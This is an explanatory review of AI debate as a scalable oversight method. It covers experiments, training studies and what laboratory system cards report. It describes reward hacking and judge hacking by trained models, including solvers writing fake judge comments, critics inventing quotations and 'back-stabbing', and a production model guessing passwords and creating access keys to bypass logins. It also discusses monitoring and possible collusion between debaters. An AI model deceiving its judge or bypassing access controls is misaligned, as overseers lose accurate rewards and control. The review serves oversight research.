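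Kenton and colleagues suspected that judging a debate was an unfamiliar task for these models because developers had tuned them to answer questions directly, and suggested fine-tuning them to judge. They also found that stronger debaters made verdicts only slightly more accurate when the debaters could read an article hidden from the judge, and saw no clear trend when there was no such article. The relation between persuasiveness and truth that Khan's group reported may therefore depend largely on debaters having information that the judge lacks.

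### What the single adviser may argue

Consultancy scores depend heavily on how often the adviser is wrong. If the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, a judge who accepts 90 percent of answers, true or false, is right half the time. On the text tasks without a hidden article, Gemini 1.5 Pro would have chosen the right answer 84 percent of the time. If it had argued for its own choices, the same judge would have been right 77 percent of the time. A debate that gets the judge to 70 percent would therefore look much better than consultancy in the first case and worse in the second.

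Fabien Roger made the case for the second comparison in *Open consultancy* (2024). He described ordinary consultancy as a one-round debate with one side removed at random, so it almost always does worse than debate. He proposed training the adviser to choose whichever answer it can defend most convincingly. If the truth is easier to defend on a given question, the adviser will learn to defend the truth, even if it would rather deceive. He also noted that this setup resembles ordinary RLHF.

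Roger argued that open consultancy could sometimes beat debate too. For example, if only a long calculation can settle a mathematical statement, a debater with an assigned side has little reason to do it in front of the judge, because half the time the result would support the opponent. An open consultant chooses its own side, so it can do the calculation first and then defend the result. Roger estimated a 70 percent chance that a trained open consultant would beat debate on QuALITY.

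One critic replied under the post that the truth isn't guaranteed to be more convincing when the judge hears only one side. An expert could give a layperson a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational, or that it is irrational, and the layperson might accept either. In a debate, the judge has to compare the two arguments. Another concern in the replies was that judges might stop paying attention once an adviser is usually right. Supervisors would then have to concentrate on the cases where it is wrong, which would bring the mix of right and wrong advice back toward half and half. An even split is therefore a reasonable way to study errors, but a poor estimate of how often an adviser would mislead anyone in practice.

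Kenton and colleagues tested the open versions without any training, by selecting sessions in which the assigned answer matched the one the model would have chosen. In open consultancy, judges believed the adviser about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they rejected far more of the wrong choices, but also more of the right ones.

Roger questioned the first version of these results, and his comments led the researchers to look for errors. In July 2024, an edit to Kenton and colleagues' online summary raised the reported accuracy of open consultancy. In the corrected results, open consultancy was at least as accurate as open debate overall, and more accurate when the article was hidden from the judge.

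However, overall accuracy is a misleading guide to which method would be better for training. If the judge simply accepts what an adviser says, and the adviser is right 84 percent of the time, the verdicts are 84 percent accurate. But right and wrong answers get the same reward, so the adviser learns nothing about which of its answers are false. Trusting the stronger model may be best for someone who only needs an answer, but a developer who wants to correct that model needs the judge to catch its mistakes, and open debate did better on this measure.

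### How far the debaters can pull ahead

Kenton's group used only a few judges, all of them within a few model generations of the debaters. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how a judge's chances change as the gap widens. They had over a dozen models play both roles, from a small version of Llama 3.2 to GPT-4o, on 20 questions from each of four collections that Kenton's group had also used. They measured general ability by the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Then they fitted separate ratings for each model's skill as a judge and as a debater, so that the judge reaches the right verdict with probability

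P = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − J)/400))

where J is the judge's rating and D is the debaters' rating. Equal ratings give a 50 percent chance.

On three of the four collections, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading a judge. On the fourth, neither rating changed much with capability. The result for debaters is encouraging for debate. A stronger model is better at deceiving a judge but also better at countering an opponent's deception, and in these games the two effects seem to have canceled out.

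Engels and colleagues calculated that oversight through debate would succeed 51.7 percent of the time against a system 400 points above the judge, even with the best choice of intermediate steps, in which each approved model helps oversee a stronger one. Their three other games had success rates between 9.4 and 13.5 percent. A debate judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, as the researchers point out, so the estimate for debate is barely above chance. In the other games, which included finding a hidden backdoor in a program, players who acted at random would almost never win. Debate therefore came first mainly because of how it is scored.

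The 400-point estimate is also an extrapolation. The strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart, so the estimate depends on straight lines fitted to a handful of questions continuing past the last measurement.

### When a critic helps

In the most recent large test, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model, the proposer, wrote its own solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic, another instance of the same model, then said whether it agreed, and both made their case to a weaker judge. The judge saw the problem and the whole solution, and had to label the solution correct or incorrect. The paper compared debate with the harder baseline, in which the proposer defended its solution with no critic present. Neither model had to defend something it believed to be false.

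The researchers scored the labels by macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. A judge that approves everything scores badly even if most solutions are correct.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +7.3 or +14.0 points, depending on the prompt |
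| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three pairings where the critic helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect solutions and rejected correct ones about as often as before. This kind of improvement is useful for training because rewarding wrong answers reinforces flawed work. Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gain, since on the programming tasks, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not help judges as much.

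Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference between pairings to two conditions. The critic has to be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than a judge that sees only the solution. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic had no meaningful advantage of this kind. The stronger model was better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairings, so that alone was not enough.

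The judge also has to check what the critic says. After full debates, the three judges that benefited had worked through the problem themselves in at least 91 percent of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. gpt-oss-20B did so in 31 percent, down from 82 percent after consultancy. It tended to summarize the disagreement instead of testing it. The judge in the 2024 logic puzzles had similarly ignored correct refutations.

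This explanation is a hypothesis, since it rests on only five pairings. The two conditions were either both met or both unmet in every pairing, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The pairings that benefited were also the most capable, which might itself explain the benefit. The first condition is also hard to check on the questions debate is meant for, because measuring whether a critic beats a judge requires problems with known answers, and those questions have none.

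The successful pairings also warrant caution, because the accuracy of the judge's labels was within three points of that of the critic's own opinion. A developer who trusted the critic could have used its opinion directly and skipped the judge. The judge becomes necessary if the critic might lie to win, but this experiment did not reward it for lying.

Rebuttals made almost no difference. Judges who read only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who read the full debate in 94 to 99 percent of cases. In the earlier studies, too, extra rounds helped little. Khan and colleagues' model judges did best after one or two rounds, and Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. This fits poorly with the 2018 theory, in which each further move lets the judge settle harder questions. One good criticism may be enough for problems of this size.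 Models without debate training may also be unable to use the later rounds effectively.

### Whether the models have to be opponents

If most of the benefit comes from one honest criticism, the two models may not need to compete. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a cooperative alternative on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly at graduate level. It paired different models, such as GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and kept only questions on which they had disagreed and one had been right. In the debate condition, each model had to defend its first answer for five turns. In the cooperative condition, the models looked for the exact point of disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, both much weaker than the models they judged.

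| Procedure | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate consultants, no interaction | 57.0% |
| Cooperative discussion | 62.1% |
| First answer of the stronger consultant, no judge | 64.6% |

Debate did worse here than showing the judge two independent explanations. Cooperation did better, but the judge contributed little to that result. The two models agreed on nearly every question, and in the cases the researchers tabulated, the judge accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. The score therefore mostly measures how often the two models convinced each other of the correct answer. On average, it was slightly lower than the stronger consultant would have scored alone. With more capable judges, debate scored about three points higher than cooperation.

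Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants are broadly honest, and argue that both methods would be similarly vulnerable to dishonest ones. The second claim is doubtful, because debate gives each model a reason to expose the other's lies, whereas two models that gain by agreeing can agree on a falsehood, and these judges would have accepted it. Irving and colleagues rejected a shared reward in 2018 for this reason. The experiment is good evidence that honest models shouldn't have to argue in front of a very weak judge, but it has little bearing on whether training needs an adversary.

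The main comparisons between debate and its alternatives are as follows.

| Study | Task | Gap | Judge | Comparison | Effect of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Questions on hidden stories | Information | GPT-4-Turbo | Assigned consultancy; no help | 76% against 54%; 48% |
| Khan and colleagues | Same | Information | People | Assigned consultancy; no help | 88% against 78%; 60% |
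| Kenton and colleagues | Questions on hidden articles | Information | Four models | Judge alone, without article | Better for three of four |
| Kenton and colleagues | Mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge | Capability | GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro | Judge alone | Small gain or none |
| Engels and colleagues | Reading, facts, logic | Both kinds | Models 400 points weaker (estimate) | Coin toss | 51.7% against 50% |
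| Elasky and colleagues | Programming, visual logic | Capability | Five weaker models | Open consultancy | Gain of 7 to 16 points in three pairings, none in two |
| Jiang and colleagues | Expert multiple choice | Capability | GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 3 4B | Cooperative discussion | 49.2% against 62.1% |

### What debaters might learn from winning

None of these debaters had trained against their judge. Selecting the best of several arguments is only a weak substitute for such training, because it can't produce an argument that the model would never have written. This selection was associated with better verdicts on the QuALITY stories, but Kenton and colleagues found that choosing the best of four arguments did not noticeably improve accuracy, and called this a mildly negative sign for debate training.

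Most of these models had also been through training that favors honesty, which may have handicapped the dishonest side. Khan and colleagues found that debaters assigned a wrong answer often conceded, so the researchers chose plausible wrong answers and adjusted the prompts to reduce this. Without the handicap, selection might help dishonest arguments more, as it did with the same group's consultants, whose arguments for wrong answers improved more than their arguments for right ones. The researchers suggest that the models were already good at defending the truth and had more to gain from exploring deception. In debate, selection favored the truth, but selecting from 16 samples doesn't show whether that would last through a long training run.

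A judge's accuracy also doesn't determine what a model learns from its verdicts. Michael wrote in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the experiments had made supervisors more accurate, while the goal is to make the trained models more accurate. Even rare errors can do harm if the same trick always causes them, because training may teach the model the trick.

In a comment on Kenton and colleagues' summary, Roger described the experiment he most wanted to see. Researchers would let an adviser choose its side, train it to be as convincing as possible, and check whether it ended up arguing for what it believed or for whatever was easiest to defend.

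## Training language models by debate

In the first training runs, unlike in the experiment Roger wanted, researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend. They could measure whether training debaters to win made the judge more accurate, but not whether it taught a model to give better answers. Studies from 2026 examined the second question.

### Early runs on hidden stories

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) described training versions of Claude 2 to debate questions from QuALITY. Each question had two possible answers and was about a story that the judge couldn't see. In earlier attempts at Anthropic, models had failed to engage with their opponents, so each debater wrote a single argument without seeing its opponent's. A debater's reward was the margin by which the judge preferred its answer, and its opponent lost the same amount. Radhakrishnan also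 trained the judge, using the correct answers to the 1,586 training questions.

On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1 to 77.7 percent over 50 training steps. A second judge, which learned from the same questions without seeing any arguments, stayed near 67 percent, so the first judge had become better at evaluating arguments. The gain came from training the judge. The debaters also became more persuasive, but this had no clear effect on accuracy when they were equally skilled. When they weren't, the difference in skill strongly affected the verdicts. The update did not compare debate with consultancy.

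In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the first gain from training the debaters alone. They used the same collection of stories and taught Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, to imitate earlier debates by people and GPT-4. Their judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts because the original version agreed with consultants 72 percent of the time. They did not train the judge on the new debaters' arguments.

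The debaters then learned through direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to produce the better of two outputs. The usual method only considers which output is better, but Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. They sampled two speeches for the same side, continued the debate from each, and recorded how confident the judge was in that side at the end. If those confidence levels are r₁ and r₂, training pushes the model to prefer the first speech with probability

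P = 1 / (1 + e^(7(r₂ − r₁)))

So if the first speech leads to 70 percent confidence and the second to 50 percent, the target is about 80 percent.

On 433 new questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only learned by imitation (p < 10⁻⁶). Training consultants in the same way made them more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate. The researchers also tried two ways of showing the judge both sides without a debate:

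| What the judge read | Accuracy, averaged over stages of training |
|---|---|
| One consultant, assigned the right answer half the time | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, judged separately and then combined | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants, read together | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Most of debate's nine-point lead over a single consultant came from showing the judge both sides. The debaters' replies to each other could account for at most two points, and judges were equally accurate in debates without replies. As in the experiments with untrained models, refutation added little to judges' accuracy, although the 2018 theory relied on it.

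Training against an opponent seemed to affect what the models learned. Trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as they had before training, while trained consultants quoted less and repeated themselves. The debaters that won most often with the training judge also tended to win most often with GPT-4o, which had not judged them in training (correlation 0.98). The correlation was only 0.51 for consultants, which suggests that they had learned tricks that worked on one particular judge. However, hiding the story from the judge and certifying quotations makes this a favorable setting for debate.

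### Choosing an answer and defending it

In the 2018 game, both debaters state an answer. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research Update: RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, found that this works badly when nobody assigns the answers. Two copies of one model often gave essentially the same solution, then agreed or argued about irrelevant details. The 2026 studies therefore replaced the two rival debaters with a proposer and a critic, the roles in Elasky and colleagues' experiment. The main measure is how often the proposer is correct, since only its answers would reach users.

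Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, imitated training by selecting from many samples. In their main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model scored every combination by how likely it thought the solution was to be correct. The critic's selection favors the critiques that lower a solution's score most, and the proposer's selection favors the solutions that score well in spite of them. Each side picks the best of n random draws, so a larger n means stronger selection. Out of N solutions, the one with the kth lowest score wins with probability

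(k/N)^n − ((k − 1)/N)^n

With N = 50 and n = 10, the highest-scoring solution wins 18 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for a random choice. Adding 20 rebuttals to every critique raised the total to about 52,500 model calls per question, at a cost of roughly $500.

On programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone made them more convincing but less often correct. Adding a critic prevented this, and adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further. A rebuttal also helped on visual puzzles but lowered accuracy on formal proofs, where the proposer gained more from extra room to think than from a debate.

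Picking the best of ten critiques instead of a random one made almost no difference. If training worked the same way, developers could use an ordinary model as the critic and train only the proposer. Gould and colleagues don't consider the question settled, because their main analysis covered only 28 questions and the estimates became noisier as selection grew stronger. Their method also treats each question separately, so it can't find a trick that fools the judge on every question, as a long training run might.

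Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, to propose and criticize solutions to competition mathematics problems, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. In the longer of their two games, the proposer gave a solution, the critic responded, the proposer replied, and the critic had the final word. On new problems, the proposer trained by debate was more accurate than one trained on the judge's verdict with no critic, but less accurate than one trained with the answer key. When the judge was as strong as the debaters, all the methods gave similar results. That judge could already tell almost perfectly which solutions were correct.

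After about 50 steps of the longer game, the weaker judge started rejecting a growing number of correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. It had also learned to call a solution correct in its first response and then denounce it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. Wells and colleagues call this a "back-stab" and attribute it to the rules of the game, which reward the critic more whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one, and let the critic speak last.

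The proposer's accuracy kept rising anyway. The training method probably explains part of this, because it compares eight attempts at the same problem and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Correct solutions can still earn above-average rewards if the judge rejects them slightly less often than wrong ones, but the proposer would learn nothing if the judge rejected all solutions equally often.

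These results are preliminary. They come from a single random seed, and the team put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the baseline. The team also did not compare the trained critic with an untrained one, which Gould's result suggests might do just as well. A run of 100 steps cost about $250, so repeating these experiments would be fairly cheap.

### Google DeepMind's solver and critic

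In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a training study that used more capable models and harder problems. One model, of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both the solver, Alice, and the critic, Bob, with different instructions for each role. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that the researchers left unchanged. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high school students. The judge could solve about 67 percent of the problems set aside for testing. Alice's accuracy started slightly below the judge's and soon passed it.

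Alice reasons in private and then writes a solution with a final answer. Bob reads the solution, also reasons in private, and writes a critique. The judge reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. The researchers sampled this verdict eight times and rewarded Alice with the share of votes in her favor, r, and Bob with 1 − r. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

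Averaging votes makes the reward less noisy. If each vote has a 75 percent chance of going to Alice, a single vote has a standard deviation of 0.43, while the average of eight independent votes has a standard deviation of 0.15. Averaging does not correct mistakes that the judge makes every time.

Bob's critiques had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and he lost reward in proportion to any excess. His private reasoning had no word limit.

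In a post about the study, Kenton and colleagues compare Bob to a highly motivated defense attorney who makes the strongest possible argument whether or not the client is guilty. Bob may even lie, as long as the pressure makes Alice's answers correct. This aim is more modest than the hope in the 2018 proposal that both debaters would learn to be honest.

### A two-point gain that lasted

The researchers compared debate with RLAIF, in which the same judge rewarded Alice without hearing from Bob, and with RLVR, in which an answer key supplied the reward.

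| Training method | Runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | 3 | 72.6% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% |
| RLVR | 1 | 77.3% |

RLVR gives a rough idea of how much the model could learn from these problems with perfect rewards. Debate recovered this share of the gap between RLAIF and RLVR:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

The 45 percent figure is less certain than the two-point gain because it also depends on a single RLVR run. If RLVR's true peak were 75.9 percent, the low end of its estimated range, debate would have recovered about two thirds of the gap. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.9 percent probability that debate peaked higher than RLAIF. They acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

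They consider debate's stability more important than its higher peak accuracy. Under RLAIF, accuracy rose, peaked and then fell, while the judge's rewards continued to rise. Under debate, accuracy leveled off about 40 percent of the way through training and stayed there. A developer with an answer key could stop an RLAIF run at its peak, but without one would see only the rising reward, and training would still seem to be going well. Comparing peaks is therefore generous to RLAIF, because in practice nobody would know when to stop.

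To measure how well the judge held up, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It combines the number of correct solutions the judge accepts (TP) and rejects (FN) with the number of wrong solutions it accepts (FP) and rejects (TN):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect judge has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1, and a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth has an MCC of 0. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts 65 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong ones has an MCC of 0.63. If Alice becomes more persuasive and the judge accepts 68 correct solutions and 25 wrong ones, its MCC drops to 0.25, although it is still right 73 percent of the time. In the actual runs, the judge's MCC declined steadily under RLAIF and stayed stable for much longer under debate.

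### What the solver and the critic learned

The RLAIF runs come close to the experiment Roger had asked for. The model first got better at mathematics, and after that it mostly got better at convincing the judge.

Her solutions began to include comments written as if by the judge or by Bob, who didn't take part in these runs. About 90 percent of her solutions did this by 30 percent of the way through training, and almost all did by 60 percent. She also used authoritative language, relied on unjustified shortcuts, and declared some problems flawed.

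In one problem, a secretary receives nine letters in order during the day and always types the one on top of the pile. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. Alice noted that any subset of the first seven letters might remain and answered 2⁷ = 128. But she had assumed that the secretary always types letter 9 first after lunch. If k of the first seven letters remain, the secretary may have already typed letter 9, or may type it before, between or after the others, at any of k + 1 points. That makes k + 2 possible orders for each set of k letters, or 704 in total. Alice's solution also stated that Bob couldn't find any flaws and added, "Very easy to follow. Correct. Easy win." The judge went through her argument and accepted it.

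Over the RLAIF runs, the judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, even though the judge never changed. Learning to persuade the judge also carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did. In runs with a fifth of the training problems, the gap between training and test rewards grew much more under RLVR than under RLAIF. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge has similar weaknesses on all questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

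With Bob in the game, Alice did not develop the same hacking behavior, although she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Bob's better critiques pointed out skipped steps or unjustified claims. In one debate, Alice had to find the minimum of an expression and chose a value at which a cubic equation has only one real root. Bob pointed out that the problem required three positive roots, and the judge ruled against her. At other times he quibbled about the wording, such as whether the numbers had to be real, which won him some votes but rarely a majority.

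Bob's reward influenced his behavior more than his instructions did. The standard prompt told him to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but rarely by the end, because conceding lowered his reward. He behaved the same way in runs where the prompt told him to argue against Alice.

### Weaker judges, dishonest instructions and failed variants

The researchers also tested a weakened judge, which could not reason before answering and had to respond in fewer than 50 words. It did worst with no critic, better with a critique, and best when Alice could also reply to the critique. With the reply, Alice became almost as accurate as she had been with the normal judge and no reply. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, a reply made no difference. This may help explain why extra rounds did so little in the experiments with untrained models,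 since a judge that can work through a problem itself needs them less.

In the two-turn version of the debates, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Alice used capital letters in her replies and accused Bob of various faults. The judge still seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics when it saw a reply.

In another test, the researchers told Alice to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake. At first she sometimes gave herself away, for example by writing that she was "supposed to give a wrong answer." But the instruction lowered her chances of winning, and during training she began to ignore it and solve problems as usual. Her peak accuracy was similar to that of a normally instructed Alice, both with and without Bob, although debate again made the judge harder to fool. When the judge was weak and both debaters were told to mislead it, Alice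 still became about as accurate as in normal debates, but Bob continued to invent errors that the judge believed.

Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. The prompt gave Alice a temporary goal that conflicted with her reward, and training removed its effect. A model that had already learned to deceive, or that detected it was in training and acted to preserve its goals, might behave differently. The experiment shows that training can override a dishonest instruction, which is much easier than removing a dishonest aim the model acts to preserve.

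Two methods without a critic did worse than ordinary RLAIF. In one, the judge compared two of Alice's solutions and rewarded the better one, but she learned to exploit its preferences even faster. In the other, she had to write her solutions in short numbered steps. Her accuracy peaked lower and then fell more steeply.

Preliminary debates that allowed draws, or that used a critic with fixed weights, also did no better than RLAIF. Kenton and colleagues concluded that Bob has to train alongside Alice. Gould and colleagues, however, found that optimizing the critic adds almost nothing. The results may differ because of how long the optimization ran. A proposer choosing among ten solutions to one question has little chance to learn what a fixed critic misses, but one trained on thousands of problems has plenty. Neither result is firm enough to settle the question.

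### Problems with the critic, the cost and the task

The word limits were essential. In preliminary runs without them, Bob's critiques grew much longer, and he won on almost every problem because the judge was biased toward longer text. Alice's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues note that Bob has a natural advantage, since he can tailor his critique to Alice's solution, while her solution has to withstand any critique. Even with the limits, he used bold text and capital letters and demanded that the judge find a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw."

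The researchers think that, with current models, debate training will probably lead to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players. But a 100-word critique may be too short to explain a subtle error, and judges most need help with the errors that are hardest to explain. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues also described judge exploitation as an open problem. They mention juries of different models as a possible remedy, because a trick that fools one judge might not fool the others.

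A better critic alone would not be enough. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept Alice's model fixed and trained Bob using the answer key. Bob learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones fairly well, but improved only slowly when the reward depended on leading the judge to the right verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, or the judge may have changed its verdict too rarely.

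Debate training also needs more computation than RLAIF. Every attempt needs a critique as well as a solution, only half of each batch trains Alice to solve problems, and she takes more steps to reach her peak performance. Using one model for both roles takes half the memory of using separate models, but what it learns as Bob may interfere with what it learns as Alice. Debate also needs additional, more complicated software, and the training is harder to get right.

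The slower training also complicates the main result. To keep the two-player game stable, Kenton and colleagues reduced the learning rate to a quarter of the RLAIF rate. A model that learns more slowly might also take longer to discover how to fool the judge, so Bob may be only partly responsible for the delay. The three RLAIF runs differed only in their random seeds, so comparing them cannot reveal how large this effect was. Running RLAIF for longer at the lower rate would be a useful check.

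The game was also much simpler than the ones in the theory. Alice and Bob exchanged two or three messages and never broke a claim into smaller disputed parts. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train Llama models with one to eight billion parameters in prover-estimator debate, the protocol designed to deal with obfuscated arguments. The prover's reward stayed low and its behavior hardly changed, while the estimator's probabilities did not reliably improve. The prover often produced subclaims that had little to do with the original claim. Guan and Hou see a basic mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn in training. However, their models were small, the debates were shallow, and the AI models that stood in for human judgment gave inconsistent answers. Because the models learned so little, the experiment is weak evidence about how the protocol would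 work with capable models.

Kenton and colleagues also warn that debate gives accurate rewards only if both sides are trying to win. Models that were already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge. They therefore want to start debate training before a model would do this. They rely on competition between the debaters to keep cooperation from developing, but their experiments did not test whether it does.

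The largest gap is that all the 2026 studies measured success on problems with checkable answers, and the DeepMind study used only mathematics. The judge had to rule on Alice's final answer, which could be correct even if her reasoning was flawed. In that respect, judging was harder than it would be if the quality of the argument also counted. But mathematics also gives a critic precise errors to point to. On questions of judgment or taste, the judge may find it much harder to distinguish a sound objection from one that is merely persuasive.

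Kenton and colleagues plan to study such tasks next. They suggest training with smaller models and using a more powerful judge, kept out of the training, instead of an answer key. That judge might share some of the smaller judge's weaknesses, so its approval would be weaker evidence than a correct answer in mathematics.

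## What laboratories report using in production

In Google DeepMind's August 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues used a publicly available model as the judge, but the model they trained to debate was for research. To learn whether any laboratory has trained a released model by debate, outsiders have to rely on what companies publish, mainly the system cards and model cards issued with new models. These cards usually describe a model's training briefly and its safety tests at length.

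### Training methods in recent system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, is more than 200 pages long but gives its general account of training in less than one page. After pretraining, Anthropic trained the model to act on the values in its constitution, a published document about how Claude should behave. Crowd workers helped by choosing between answers and testing the model's safety. The card also reviews in detail the reinforcement learning, in which the model practiced tasks such as coding, mathematics and operating a computer, and a language model or a fixed rule graded its work.

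Anthropic reports using human ratings, written principles, AI raters and checkable rewards. Neither the account of training nor the review of reinforcement learning mentions debate. Anthropic released the next version, Fable 5.2, in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful differences between the training section of its card and those of earlier cards.

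OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has an even shorter section on training. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to teach its models to reason before they answer, try different strategies and recognize their mistakes. It attributes Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from the mix of pretraining data to its "grading during reinforcement learning." Neither the safety overview nor the training section explains how the grading changed or mentions debate.

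Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists instruction-tuning data, reinforcement-learning data and human-preference data. Google gives the same list for its open-weight model Gemma 4. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about one page on model training and more than 75 on dangerous capabilities and loss of control, according to its contents page.

Chinese developers of open-weight models have often published more about their methods. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, for example, have reported training methods that do not use debate. In 2025, DeepSeek described training its R1 model largely on problems whose answers a program could check. For tasks with no such check, Moonshot AI had its Kimi K2 model compare pairs of its own answers using rubrics, or written lists of criteria.

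### Reward hacking in a production run

Anthropic's review also describes how the company handled reward hacking without debate. Early in the training of Mythos 5.1, researchers noticed that some computer-use tasks began at a login screen but gave the model no password. The model could earn a reward by guessing common passwords, such as "admin123," or, in more extreme cases, by creating new access keys to bypass the login. The researchers then built a separate test with similar login screens. Every production Claude model they tried guessed passwords in every attempt, and Mythos 5.1 did something more serious in about a fifth of its attempts.

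After an audit, Anthropic concluded that around half of its computer-use environments either rewarded hacking or left room for it, and removed them from future runs until it could improve them. The company had tested new environments before using them, but partly with older models that weren't capable enough to find some of the hacks a stronger model found. Scalable oversight is meant to solve this kind of problem. Anthropic has since given the checkers more time and better tools and instructions, and it reports that weaker models now find more of the hacks.

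Older models also monitored the training run. Claude Opus 4.8 read samples from every training step and looked for cases where Mythos 5.1, the new model, had obtained answers or hidden tests from outside the task and been rewarded for it. In a large family of coding environments, it found such cases in about 0.06 percent of Mythos 5.1's task attempts, compared with 0.12 to 0.44 percent for earlier models. Unrewarded attempts to cheat were far more common. In the environments Mythos 5.1 shared with recent models, Opus 4.8 flagged 20 to 28 percent of episodes for every model.

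These rates include only the cheating that Opus 4.8 could recognize. Kenton and colleagues could use an answer key to find what their judge missed, but a production run on open-ended tasks has no equivalent.

At the start of reinforcement learning, Mythos 5.1 also reasoned about its grader in most of the longer coding episodes, even though the instructions hadn't mentioned one. In environments meant to teach alignment, the rate was about 5 percent at the end of training. Anthropic doesn't think most of these cases involved exploiting the grader. The cases still support the point debate's inventors made in 2018, that the risk of teaching deception is not unique to debate, since ordinary reinforcement learning also gives a model reason to think about how to satisfy its grader.

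### How much the missing mention proves

The 2026 paper on comprehension audits found no documented production use of methods such as debate, and the training descriptions above contain no counterexample. This supports only the claim that no public record found so far shows debate being used to train a released model.

The lack of any mention of debate is strong evidence that companies don't use it only if they would disclose using it. OpenAI's phrase "grading during reinforcement learning" is broad enough that it could include a critic that argues against the model's answers. Disclosures required by European law wouldn't necessarily reveal the use of debate either. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published under the EU's AI Act, covers the types and quantities of training data, and a company could describe its data fully without explaining how it calculated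 rewards.

One reason to doubt that debate is in wide but unreported use is that companies like to publicize safety methods that work. OpenAI named the method it used to make Astra resistant to malicious instructions and reported how much the model improved. It would have similar reasons to describe a successful debate method.

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote that, to their knowledge, theirs was the first work to show that training all of a highly capable model's weights through debate, on problems the model had not already mastered, reduces reward hacking and raises peak accuracy. They would be unlikely to write this if Google DeepMind had already established the same result in production. The statement is weaker evidence about Anthropic and OpenAI, whose internal work the researchers may not know, and it doesn't show what any company has done since.

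### Near relatives of debate

A training method would count as production use of debate only if it rewarded a critic or second debater when the model's answer lost, had a judge hear the argument before deciding, and used the verdicts to update the weights of a released model. Several methods meet some of these conditions.

| Method | What it shares with debate | What it lacks | Reported for released models? |
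|---|---|---|---|
| AI raters | A model's verdict supplies the reward | Anyone arguing against the answer | Yes |
| Self-critique | Objections to the answer | A critic that gains by finding flaws | Yes |
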